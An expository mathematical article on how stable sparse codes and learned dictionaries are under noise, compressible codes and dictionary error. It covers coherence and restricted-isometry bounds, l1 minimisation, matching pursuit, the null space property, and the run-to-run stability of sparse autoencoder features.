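# Stability of sparse codes and dictionaries under noise and approximate sparsity

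## What does it mean for a sparse code or a dictionary to be stable?

Sparse coding describes a signal (an image patch, a sound, a vector of activity inside a neural network) as a combination of a few vectors, called atoms, drawn from a large collection called a dictionary. The JPEG image format does something similar when it rewrites pixels as a sum of cosine waves, most of which have tiny coefficients, and treats those coefficients as zero. JPEG-2000 does the same with wavelets, which suit sharp edges better. As Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, real signals often mix content that suits sinusoids with content that suits wavelets, which is a reason to pool sinusoids and wavelets into one dictionary. The pooled dictionary has twice as many atoms as the signal has dimensions.

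In symbols, the model is

y = Ax + e.

Here y is a signal with n entries, and the dictionary A is an n × m matrix whose columns are the atoms, each scaled to length 1. The code x has m coefficients, one per atom. The usual assumption about the noise e is only that its length is at most η. A dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds n. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and the positions of those entries form its support, which identifies the active atoms.

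An overcomplete dictionary A has more atoms than dimensions, so the equation Ax = y has infinitely many solutions for any signal y that is a linear combination of the atoms. The signal alone therefore does not determine its code, but requiring the code to be sparse narrows the choice.

### Two problems, and what uniqueness settles

In the easier problem, A is known and only x is unknown. This problem arises in compressed sensing, where engineers take a small number of measurements of a sparse signal and can often design A. In the harder problem, dictionary learning, A is also unknown. We are given only many samples y₁, …, y_N and must find a dictionary and a sparse code for every sample together.

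When the dictionary A is known and there is no noise, a signal has at most one k-sparse code if every set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly independent, a property known as the spark condition. If two different k-sparse codes produced the same signal, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and A would send it to zero, so the corresponding atoms would be linearly dependent. For example, in a dictionary of 200 random Gaussian atoms in 100 dimensions, any 100 atoms are linearly independent with probability one, so a code with 50 or fewer nonzero entries is the sparsest possible for its signal.

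Dictionary learning cannot be unique in quite that sense, because the signals stay the same if we swap two atoms along with their coefficients, or double an atom and halve its coefficients. At best, the original dictionary A equals BPD, where B is the recovered dictionary, P is a matrix that reorders columns and D is a diagonal matrix that rescales them. If B's atoms also have length 1, D can change only their signs. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that order and scale are the only ambiguity, provided A satisfies the spark condition and the samples are varied enough. One version of their result requires k + 1 randomly drawn codes for each possible support, which comes to 4,560 samples for 20 atoms used three at a time. Their theorems put no condition on B, so any method that reproduces the data exactly with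 k-sparse codes has recovered the original dictionary up to order and scale.

### Why uniqueness is not enough

All of this assumes an exact equation, but a typical noise vector moves y away from every combination of k atoms, so no exact k-sparse code exists. We can instead accept any k-sparse code whose reconstruction is within η of y. Many codes usually qualify, because if a code's error is less than η, changing its coefficients slightly gives another acceptable code. The question is then how far apart the acceptable codes can be, and linear independence gives no useful limit on that distance.

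A code can be unique and still be sensitive to noise. Suppose a dictionary A has two atoms of length 1 that are 5 degrees apart. They are independent, so every noiseless signal in the plane they span has exactly one code. Solving for the two coefficients means inverting A, which in the worst case multiplies noise by one over the smallest singular value of A, the least factor by which A stretches any vector. The inner products of the atoms form a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and cos 5° off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 + cos 5° and 1 − cos 5°, and the singular values of A are their square roots. The smaller is √(1 − cos 5°), about 0.062, so the error in the coefficients can be about 16 times as large as the noise.

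Suppose the true code is (1, 1), which gives a signal of length just under 2, and add noise of length 0.1 along the difference between the atoms. Solving for the code now gives (2.15, −0.15), so noise of 5 percent has replaced an equal blend with mostly one atom. The wrong code reproduces the noisy signal perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error. The same amount of noise along the sum of the atoms would have moved the code by only 0.07. The number of active atoms is also uncertain, because either atom alone, with a coefficient of about 2, comes within 0.09 of the noiseless signal, which is inside the tolerance.

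The factor of 16 is an example of a stability constant, the number by which a bound multiplies the noise level to limit the error. Halving a small angle between the atoms roughly doubles the constant, so it can grow without limit even though the atoms stay independent until they coincide. A large constant can make a bound vacuous, meaning that its conditions fail in the case at hand or that it allows an error as large as the quantity being estimated. In the example, this happens once the noise exceeds 4.4 percent of the signal's length.

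When A is known and satisfies the spark condition, uniqueness implies that some finite stability constant exists, because A maps every 2k-sparse vector of length 1 to a nonzero vector and the lengths of these images have a positive minimum. Uniqueness does not determine how small that minimum is.

Nearly parallel atoms also occur in practice. Astronomers and seismologists want dictionaries of very closely spaced sinusoids to get finer frequency resolution than their data length normally allows. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) cites earlier work by Wohlberg that found such dictionaries extremely sensitive to noise, even under sparsity constraints.

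### A definition of stability

For dictionary learning, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) give a useful definition of stability in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. The noiseless signals are Ax₁, …, Ax_N, where A is the true dictionary and each code xᵢ is k-sparse. This representation is stable if, for any tolerances α > 0 on the atoms and β > 0 on the codes, there is an ε > 0 such that whenever a dictionary B of the same size and k-sparse codes reproduce every signal to within ε, each atom of B is within α of the true atom and each code is within β of the true code, after reordering and rescaling.

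If the noise has length at most η and B fits the noisy samples to within η, then B fits the noiseless signals to within 2η, by the triangle inequality. So η ≤ ε/2 is enough for B to fit the noiseless signals to within ε.

The definition covers every solution that fits, whichever algorithm produced it. That makes it strong, and it also means that stability is no help in finding a solution. Nor does the bare definition fix the size of ε, which could be uselessly small. (The theorem that Garfinkle and Hillar go on to prove supplies an explicit value.)

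The noise must be limited, as their small counterexample shows. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular and each sample is a single atom with coefficient 1. A second dictionary replaces the first two atoms with their average and leaves a spare column. It misses the samples of those two atoms by about 0.71 each and fits the rest exactly. If noise moves each of the two samples halfway towards the average, a distance of about 0.35, both dictionaries fit equally well, and no method could tell from these samples which one is true.

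### Measuring how close a dictionary is to trouble

Stability bounds depend mainly on two numbers. The first, the mutual coherence M, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. It is 0 when all atoms are perpendicular and 0.996 for two atoms 5 degrees apart. For an overcomplete dictionary, with m atoms in n < m dimensions, M is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is about 0.07 for 200 atoms in 100 dimensions.

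Coherence is easy to compute but gives a crude bound. If a dictionary has coherence M, the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with fewer than (1 + 1/M)/2 nonzero entries. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions and measured a coherence of 0.424, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single nonzero entry. For the same dictionary, the spark argument guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to 50 nonzero entries.

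The restricted isometry constant looks at groups of atoms rather than pairs. For a given k it is the smallest δ such that

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every k-sparse x,

where ‖x‖ is ordinary length. A small δ means that any k atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. For k = 2 and unit-length atoms, δ is exactly M. For larger k it registers dependence that no pair reveals. Three atoms in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, have a coherence of only 0.5, yet they are linearly dependent, and so δ for k = 3 is 1.

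If the support were known, one could solve for the active coefficients by least squares. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, use this case to show that the error depends on the singular values of the matrix of active atoms. None of those singular values is below √(1 − δ), so least squares amplifies the noise by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − δ). But δ is hard to compute directly, because doing so means examining every group of k atoms. With 200 atoms and k = 10, there are about 22 quadrillion groups.

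### Noise, tails and wrong dictionaries

Even without noise in the signal, the ideal fails when the code's small entries are not exactly zero. Bruckstein and colleagues write that "a vector of real data would rarely be representable" with many strict zeros. A code is compressible if its k largest entries approximate it well, and the remaining entries are its tail. Candes and colleagues use a more specific definition, which requires the entries, sorted by size, to fall off at least as fast as a power law. Photographs come close to this, as Davenport, Duarte and colleagues illustrate in *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* by rebuilding a natural image from the largest 10 percent of its wavelet coefficients.

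The size of a code's tail depends on the norm used to measure it, so it matters a good deal which norm a bound uses. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the ordinary length, and the l1 norm is the sum of absolute values. If a code has ten entries of 1 and a tail of a thousand entries of 0.01, the tail's l2 norm is a tenth of the large part's, and the tail holds about 1 percent of the sum of squares. In the l1 norm, the tail and the large part are equal, at 10 each.

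The dictionary itself may also be wrong, because someone estimated it from data or chose it for convenience. Someone who works with B when the signal came from A faces

y = Bx + (A − B)x + e,

with an extra error (A − B)x whose length is at most the l1 norm of the code times the largest error in any atom.

All of these errors can be included in the noise term e. A tail adds a term whose length is at most the tail's l1 norm, and a wrong dictionary adds (A − B)x. A theorem about bounded noise then applies, but it ignores the structure of each error. Measurement noise need not depend on the code, whereas a tail is made of dictionary atoms with small coefficients. Dictionary error grows with the signal and has the same direction whenever the same atoms are active with the same coefficients, so it does not average out over many samples as random noise might.

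### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, often a language model. Here y is an activation, the vector of numbers at one place in the model as it processes a piece of text. The SAE's encoder multiplies y by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the resulting entries to zero, which yields a sparse code. Its decoder multiplies the code by a learned dictionary to rebuild the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), presents SAEs as a modern form of dictionary learning. Classical methods run an optimisation for every signal, which is too slow at this scale, whereas an SAE predicts the code in a single pass. The activation minus its rebuilt version is the reconstruction error, which researchers often report as the fraction of variance unexplained.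 Some of this error may be dense residue, made of many small contributions or directions active on most inputs. Researchers read individual atoms (they usually say "features") as concepts, and they switch atoms on or off to steer the model. If a second training run on the same data gives different atoms, it is unclear which of them reflect the model and which are accidents of the run. This is why researchers are interested in stable features. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes how agreement across random seeds has come to serve as a proxy for a feature being real.

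That agreement, run-to-run stability, differs from the property Garfinkle and Hillar defined because it compares two learned dictionaries with each other, not with a true dictionary A. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give dictionaries that agree within one tolerance and codes that agree within another, up to the order and sign of the atoms. Their definition doesn't limit the size of the tolerances, so it implies close agreement only when they are small.

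If there is a true dictionary A, run-to-run stability is necessary for recovering it, because two dictionaries that are both close to A are close to each other. But stability isn't sufficient. Brzozowski and Chung examined a type of SAE reputed to be highly stable and found that its runs all started from the same initial dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training.

Two SAEs with the same dictionary could still represent the same activation with different atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on a nonnegligible share of inputs. The simplest example is a dictionary that contains the same atom twice, since the coefficient can be assigned to either copy.

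## How far can noise move the code when the dictionary is known?

Suppose we know the dictionary A in the model y = Ax + e, where the code x is k-sparse and the noise e has length at most η. A natural estimate of x is the sparsest code x̂ that reproduces y to within η. Its error is h = x̂ − x. Donoho and colleagues proved an upper bound on the length of h that depends only on k, η and the mutual coherence M of A.

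### A bound from coherence

The true code x is within the tolerance, since Ax differs from y by e. The sparsest acceptable code x̂ therefore has at most k nonzero entries, and h, the difference of two k-sparse codes, has at most 2k. Ax̂ and Ax both lie within η of y, so ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2η by the triangle inequality.

It remains to show that A cannot map a long 2k-sparse vector to a short one. The squared length of Ah is a sum over pairs of atoms, in which each pair contributes hᵢhⱼ times the inner product of the two atoms. Pairing each atom with itself gives ‖h‖² in total. A pair of different atoms can subtract at most M|hᵢ||hⱼ|. Adding these up gives

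‖Ah‖² ≥ (1 + M)‖h‖² − M‖h‖₁²,

where ‖h‖₁ is the l1 norm. A vector with 2k nonzero entries satisfies ‖h‖₁² ≤ 2k‖h‖², so

‖Ah‖² ≥ (1 − M(2k − 1))‖h‖².

Put differently, the smallest squared singular value of any 2k atoms is at least 1 − M(2k − 1). Since ‖Ah‖ is at most 2η,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2η / √(1 − M(2k − 1)).

The quantity under the root is positive when k < (1 + 1/M)/2, which is also the range in which coherence guarantees uniqueness. If we don't know the noise level and set the tolerance to a larger value τ, then η + τ replaces 2η. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) includes this case in its restatement of the theorem.

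The factor that multiplies 2η grows slowly with k at first and then very fast. With M = 0.05, it is 1.35 at k = 5 and 4.47 at k = 10. At k = 11 the quantity under the root is negative, so the theorem no longer applies.

For some dictionaries this limit cannot be raised. One example is the set of 21 unit vectors that point from the centre of a regular simplex in 20 dimensions to its corners. Every pair has inner product −0.05, and the vectors sum to zero. Eleven of them, each with coefficient 1, therefore give the same signal as the other ten, each with coefficient −1, so an 11-sparse code need not be the sparsest one for its signal.

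The bound is also exact at k = 10 for this dictionary. Suppose the true code uses ten atoms with coefficient 1, and another code uses ten of the remaining eleven with coefficient −1. Their signals are 1 apart, but the codes are 4.47 apart. Noise of length 0.5, about 21 percent of the true signal's length, can put y halfway between the two signals, and then both codes fit equally well even though they share no atoms.

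### Methods that avoid the search over supports

Finding the sparsest acceptable code generally means trying sets of atoms one by one, which soon becomes infeasible as k grows. A common substitute is l1 minimisation, which picks the code with the smallest l1 norm among all codes that reproduce y to within η. This problem is convex, and standard solvers can handle large instances.

The estimate may now have more than k nonzero entries, so h need not be 2k-sparse, but something almost as good holds. The true code is acceptable, so ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁. Any entries that x̂ has outside the true support add to its l1 norm, and it has to save at least as much on the true support. The entries of h outside the support therefore add up, in absolute value, to no more than those inside. It follows that ‖h‖₁ is at most 2√k‖h‖, and hence ‖h‖₁² ≤ 4k‖h‖². Before, the factor was 2k. Putting 4k into the same inequality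 gives

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2η / √(1 − M(4k − 1)), for k < (1 + 1/M)/4.

So l1 minimisation gets the same constant at k that the sparsest code gets at 2k, and the admissible sparsity is half as large.

Part of this loss comes from the proof. Earlier work showed that, without noise, l1 minimisation recovers the code exactly for k up to (1 + 1/M)/2, and Donoho and colleagues acknowledge that their result is slack by a factor of two in that case. *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations* (Tseng, 2009) removes most of this slack. When M is small, its bound applies for k up to roughly 1/(2M), and it stays finite where the older bound becomes infinite. It also covers tolerances set too low because the noise was underestimated.

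The two estimates can be far apart when coherence is high. Tseng gives a noiseless example in which all atoms but one are perpendicular to each other, and the remaining atom points almost opposite to the first. The sparsest code for a certain signal uses only these two atoms, with huge coefficients whose contributions nearly cancel. The code with the smallest l1 norm uses all the perpendicular atoms, with moderate coefficients. The distance between the two codes grows without limit as M approaches 1.

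Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative. At each step it adds the atom most correlated with the part of y still unexplained, then refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares. It stops when the unexplained part has norm at most η. If every nonzero coefficient of x is at least 2η/(1 − M(2k − 1)) in absolute value, the method picks exactly the active atoms. The error is then at most η/√(1 − M(k − 1)), because only k atoms are involved and the noise counts once.

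This limit is lower than the other two, but it holds only locally, because enough noise breaks the condition on the coefficients for any given code. The bounds for the sparsest code and for l1 minimisation hold at any noise level. The table shows all three error limits for M = 0.05, in multiples of η.

| k | Sparsest code | l1 minimisation | Matching pursuit | Smallest coefficient matching pursuit needs |
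| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.98 | 1.05 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 8.94 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| 8 | 4.00 | no bound | 1.24 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 8.94 | no bound | 1.35 | 40.0 |

A coherence of 0.05 is low. For the random dictionary in the previous section, with M = 0.424, the l1 bound of Donoho and colleagues does not cover even k = 1.

Donoho and colleagues knew their bounds were loose, and they headed one section "Excessive pessimism?". They built a dictionary from two orthogonal bases, the standard basis and the Hadamard basis (whose vectors have entries of equal size and varying sign). They drew random codes with one, two or three nonzero entries, the range their l1 theorem allowed, and added Gaussian noise rescaled to a fixed length. They then ran l1 minimisation and matching pursuit on 30,000 of these signals. The l1 error grew in proportion to the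 noise, as the theorem predicts, but was far below the bound in most trials. l1 minimisation also identified the support almost perfectly. Matching pursuit did somewhat worse, but it remained stable even where the coefficients were too small for its theorem to apply.

These trials used random codes and random noise, so they don't contradict the simplex example. They show that the worst case is uncommon for this dictionary.

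### Measuring groups of atoms

The coherence argument treats every pair of atoms in a group as if it were the worst pair. The restricted isometry constant for 2k-sparse vectors, δ₂ₖ, avoids this. By definition, ‖Ah‖² ≥ (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖h‖² for every 2k-sparse h, so the error of the sparsest acceptable code is at most 2η/√(1 − δ₂ₖ).

Uniqueness depends only on the lower bound in the definition. A must not send any nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, but how much it stretches a vector doesn't matter. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, note that authors often misstate the uniqueness condition for this reason.

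The argument is harder for l1 minimisation because h is not sparse. Candes and colleagues proved that if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, the error is at most Cη, where the constant C is about 8.82 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5 and 10.47 when δ₄ₖ = 1/4.

Their proof starts from the two facts used above, that ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2η and that the l1 norm of h is at least as large on the true support as off it. They sort the entries of h outside the support by magnitude and cut them into blocks of 3k, largest first. No entry in a block can exceed the average magnitude of the block before it, so the lengths of all blocks after the first add up to at most 1/√3 times the length of h on the true support.

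Most of h therefore sits on 4k positions, namely the k true ones and the first block. Let h′ be this part of h. A shortens h′ by a factor of √(1 − δ₄ₖ) at worst, and the later blocks can cancel at most √((1 + δ₃ₖ)/3) times the length of h′. So

‖Ah‖ ≥ (√(1 − δ₄ₖ) − √((1 + δ₃ₖ)/3)) ‖h′‖.

The bracket is positive exactly when δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2. The bound then follows from ‖h‖ ≤ √(4/3) ‖h′‖ and ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2η. The constant is about 25 when δ₃ₖ and δ₄ₖ are both 0.4 and grows without limit as they approach 0.5.

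Many authors then improved the condition, and Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, found the best possible one of its kind. It is enough that δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, about 0.707, and the error is then at most

2η √(2(1 + δ₂ₖ)) / (1 − √2 δ₂ₖ).

At δ₂ₖ = 0.2 this comes to 4.32η, about half of what the earlier theorem gives at δ₄ₖ = 0.2. The next table compares it with the limit for the sparsest code, in multiples of η.

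| δ₂ₖ | Sparsest code | l1 minimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 4.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 3.16 | 23.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.65 | 367 |

Cai and Zhang show that l1 minimisation can fail above 1/√2, even without noise. For any small margin above this limit and a large enough k, they construct a dictionary within that margin and a k-sparse code that the method does not recover. With noise, the estimate of this code does not approach the true code as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever the tolerance.

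In their construction at k = 100, the dictionary sends to zero a vector with 100 entries of 1 and 241 entries of about −0.414. A code with 100 ones therefore gives the same signal as a code with 241 entries of about 0.414 at other positions. Their l1 norms are 100 and about 99.8, so l1 minimisation fails to recover the 100-sparse code, even though that code is unique and a search for the sparsest code would find it.

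The atoms in this example have length about 1.3. Scaling them to length 1 would make δ₂ₖ about 0.83, so the example does not show that 1/√2 is the exact limit for dictionaries with unit-length atoms.

### Random dictionaries and the problem of checking

Restricted isometry allows far larger k than coherence when the atoms point in random directions. In n dimensions, the inner product of two random atoms is typically about 1/√n. The coherence bound assumes that the inner products within a group of 2k atoms all add up, which could make the group linearly dependent once k reaches the order of √n. In a random dictionary, however, they have mixed signs and largely cancel. Blanchard and colleagues give the expected smallest squared singular value of s random atoms as about (1 − √(s/n))², which stays well above zero until s is close to n. The worst group has a smaller value than the typical one,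 which lowers the allowed k by a logarithmic factor. Candes and colleagues get stable recovery for k up to a constant times n/log(m/n).

The constants matter at realistic sizes. Cai and Zhang estimated that about 83.7·k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a random dictionary to satisfy their condition (logarithms here are natural). Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact threshold for Gaussian dictionaries when k stays fixed and the dictionary grows. The condition δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 holds if n exceeds about 23.2·k·log m and fails if n is smaller, in each case with probability tending to one.

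The next table uses this threshold as an approximation for dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions. The coherence column uses M ≈ √(4 log m / n), the usual size of the largest inner product among m random directions.

| Dimensions n | Atoms m | Largest k from coherence (l1 bound of Donoho and colleagues) | Largest k from restricted isometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 5 |
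| 10,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 11 | 352 |

Even the larger numbers are much smaller than what l1 minimisation achieves. A plot in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that, for random matrices without noise and a given sparsity, l1 minimisation almost always succeeds above a certain number of measurements and almost always fails below it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a result that roughly 2k·log(m/n) measurements are enough when k is a small fraction of m. For a million atoms in 10,000 dimensions, this allows k of about 1,090, while the restricted isometry threshold allows 31. They conclude that restricted isometry is "dramatically weaker" than two other ways of analysing l1 minimisation on Gaussian matrices. But the same restricted isometry argument also proves stability to noise and applies to many other dictionaries and algorithms.

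When someone else has supplied the dictionary, its restricted isometry constant is also hard to check. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira and Dobriban, 2012) shows that an efficient test for whether a matrix has restricted isometry constant at most δ would also solve the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no such test exists unless P = NP. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) shows that even deciding whether the constant is below 1 is hard, because it is equivalent to deciding whether some set of k atoms is linearly dependent.

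*Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) proves that even approximate answers are hard to get for every δ between 0 and 1, although the proof rules out only approximations very close to exact. It leaves open how hard the problem is for typical random matrices. These results concern the worst case over all matrices, so they don't exclude a quick certificate for a particular dictionary.

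An engineer who draws a dictionary at random can rely on probability theory instead of checking its restricted isometry constant, but no such theorem covers a learned dictionary. The coherence M can be computed for any dictionary, and *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) uses it to bound the restricted isometry constant for groups of s atoms: δₛ ≤ (s − 1)M. With M = 0.05, Cai and Zhang's condition then covers l1 minimisation up to k = 7, two more than the original coherence theorem, but the error limit at k = 7 is 45η. Restricted isometry therefore loses most of its advantage when we have to estimate the constant from coherence.

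### Stability up to the uniqueness limit

The coherence condition and Cai and Zhang's condition both guarantee stability only for codes much sparser than uniqueness requires. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten consider a dictionary made of two orthonormal bases, with 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions and the lowest coherence such a pair can have. If every set of 500 atoms is linearly independent, every code with up to 250 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one for its signal. The coherence theorem guarantees stability only for codes with up to 11 nonzero entries.

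As the previous section noted, uniqueness implies that some finite stability constant exists. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten give one for the sparsest acceptable code over the whole range. The proof is the one at the start of this section with the coherence estimate left out. Let σ₂ₖ be the smallest singular value found in any group of 2k atoms. Since h is 2k-sparse and ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2η,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2η/σ₂ₖ.

Adding atoms to a group never raises its smallest singular value, so sparser codes have better bounds. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten also extend the result to any estimate within tolerance that is sparse enough to be unique, however it was found. The constant then uses the smallest singular value over all groups of the largest size at which every group is linearly independent.

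The limit on how far noise can move the code grows as σ₂ₖ shrinks. For an average group of 2k atoms in a random dictionary with n = 500, the formula from Blanchard and colleagues gives a smallest singular value of about 1 − √(2k/500). The limit is then 2.5η at k = 11, 6.8η at k = 125 and 99η at k = 240. At k = 250 the atoms form a square matrix whose smallest singular value is on the order of 1/500, which gives a limit of about 1,000η.

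The theorem's bound depends on the worst group of 500 atoms, though, and at k = 250 there are about 10²⁹⁹ such groups, too many to search. The worst group will have a far smaller singular value than the average one. So although every unique code is formally stable, the bound near the uniqueness limit is vacuous unless the noise is extremely small.

### Random noise does less damage

All these bounds cover noise in the worst possible direction. Ben-Haim and colleagues explain why any such bound must be proportional to η. Suppose an oracle gives us the true support, so we only have to fit k coefficients by least squares. If the noise is a combination of the active atoms, least squares fits all of it along with the signal.

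Random noise rarely does this. Let the entries of e be independent Gaussians with variance σ², so that its expected squared length is nσ². Such noise has no preferred direction, so on average a fraction k/n of its squared length lies in the k-dimensional span of the active atoms. The rest is perpendicular to every active atom and has no effect on the least-squares fit. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the part that affects the fit has on average 1 percent of the squared length, which makes it about a tenth as long as the full noise vector.

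The error in the coefficients is slightly larger if the active atoms are not quite perpendicular. Ben-Haim and colleagues show that when k < 1/(3M), the expected squared error of the oracle fit is at most 1.5kσ². In the example, this gives an error of at most about 3.9σ, while the noise has length about 32σ. For worst-case noise under the same condition on k, they quote a theorem by Tropp that bounds the error of an l1 method by 4.22η in each coefficient, or about 133σ here.

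Without an oracle, a method also has to find the support. Ben-Haim and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions and with high probability, the penalised form of l1 minimisation, matching pursuit and simple thresholding each have a squared error within a factor of a constant times log m of the oracle's. Thresholding keeps the k atoms most correlated with y.

The proven constants can be large. Cai and Zhang give a similar guarantee for a variant of l1 minimisation that limits how strongly any atom may correlate with the unexplained part of the signal. For n = 100,000, m = 200,000, k = 10 and δ₂ₖ = 0.2, their guarantee limits the error to about 350σ with probability at least 0.83. Their worst-case bound for ordinary l1 minimisation is about 1,370σ, and the oracle's typical error is between 3σ and 4σ. The theorem therefore guarantees only a small part of the gain expected from the k/n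 argument.

The same argument explains some of the gap in the simulations by Donoho and colleagues. Their signals had more than 120 dimensions and at most three active atoms. On average, less than 3 percent of the noise's squared length fell in the span of those atoms, but the bounds they plotted allowed for all of it.

The share k/n depends on the noise having no preferred direction. But a large share of the signal from a code's tail can lie in the span of the active atoms.

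## What happens when the code has many small entries instead of exact zeros?

The bounds so far assume that x has at most k nonzero entries. Suppose instead that x has k large entries and that the rest, its tail, are small but not zero. A method given only the n numbers in y generally cannot reproduce all m entries of x, so its error is usually judged against the best k-term error, the smallest distance from x to any k-sparse vector. The nearest such vector keeps the k largest entries and replaces the others with zeros, so the best k-term error is the size of the tail. Let t₁ be the tail's l1 norm and t₂ its l2 norm.

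Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009), in *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation*, call a method instance optimal of order k if there is a constant C such that, for every code x, its error in recovering x from the noiseless signal Ax is at most C times the best k-term error of x in the same norm. This standard is demanding because finding the k largest entries requires knowing all m, and the method is given only the signal, not the entries. A k-sparse code has no tail, meaning no nonzero entries beyond its k largest, so an instance optimal method recovers it exactly. For any other code, the permitted error depends on that code's tail.

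### The null space property

Without noise, the difficulty comes from the null space of A, the set of vectors v with Av = 0. Codes x and x + v give the same signal, so no method can tell them apart. This is a serious problem if a few entries of v hold most of its magnitude, because then a sparse code with large entries gives the same signal as a code with only small entries.

The null space property of order k rules this out. For a set S of k positions, let v_S be the part of v on S and v_R the rest. The property requires

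‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_R‖₁

for every nonzero v in the null space and every such S. As Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) explain in *Compressive Sensing*, it holds exactly when l1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code from its noiseless signal. Cai and Zhang's counterexample just fails to have the property, because its null space contains a vector whose 100 largest entries slightly outweigh the rest in the l1 norm.

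Noise calls for a stronger version that covers all vectors v, including those outside the null space. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, use the form

‖v_S‖ ≤ (ρ/√k)‖v_R‖₁ + τ‖Av‖,

with ρ < 1 and τ > 0. So v may sit mostly on k positions, provided that A does not shrink it too much. For a k-sparse v the inequality becomes ‖Av‖ ≥ ‖v‖/τ, which means that τ is at least one over the smallest singular value of any k atoms. The restricted isometry condition δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 implies a slightly weaker version, with the l1 norm on the left.

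The error bound for l1 minimisation follows in a few lines. Let h = x̂ − x be the error and let S hold the k largest entries of x. As before, ‖Ah‖ ≤ 2η and ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁. Outside S, the error h is at most the l1 norm of x̂ there plus t₁. Since x̂ has no larger an l1 norm than x, its own part outside S is at most t₁ + ‖h_S‖₁. Together,

‖h_R‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁ + 2t₁.

The robust property, multiplied by √k, gives ‖h_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖h_R‖₁ + 2τη√k. Solving the two inequalities yields

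‖h‖₁ ≤ (2(1 + ρ)t₁ + 4τη√k) / (1 − ρ).

To get from the l1 norm to ordinary length, apply the property again with S holding the k largest entries of h. The other entries of h have length at most ‖h‖₁/√k, so ‖h‖ ≤ (1 + ρ)‖h‖₁/√k + 2τη. The result is

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C t₁/√k + Dη,

with C = 2(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ) and D = 2τ(3 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). These are the constants in Lu's textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). C is at least 2, and it reaches 9 at ρ = 0.5 and 72 at ρ = 0.9.

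Needell and Vershynin, in *Signal recovery from incomplete and inaccurate measurements via ROMP*, credit Candes and colleagues with the first bound of this form. Chen and Maleki (2026), in *Instance Optimal Sparse Recovery from Nonlinear Observations*, list several methods that have since matched it, including iterative hard thresholding, which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps only the k largest entries after each one.

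Kueng and Jung found that ordinary least squares restricted to nonnegative codes can be stable without an l1 term or advance knowledge of η. Suppose that all atoms have a positive inner product with some vector t. The inner product of t with the signal is then a weighted sum of the coefficients with positive weights, so the signal roughly determines the code's l1 norm, and minimising that norm adds little. If the dictionary also has the null space property, this form of least squares is stable, and the result extends to approximately sparse codes.

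### Why the l2 guarantee costs so much more

If we measure both the error and the tail in the l1 norm, instance optimality of order k requires on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. Cohen and colleagues show that random dictionaries achieve this with l1 minimisation. For exactly sparse codes without noise, 2k dimensions are enough in principle, but the standard examples of dictionaries with so few dimensions are numerically unstable.

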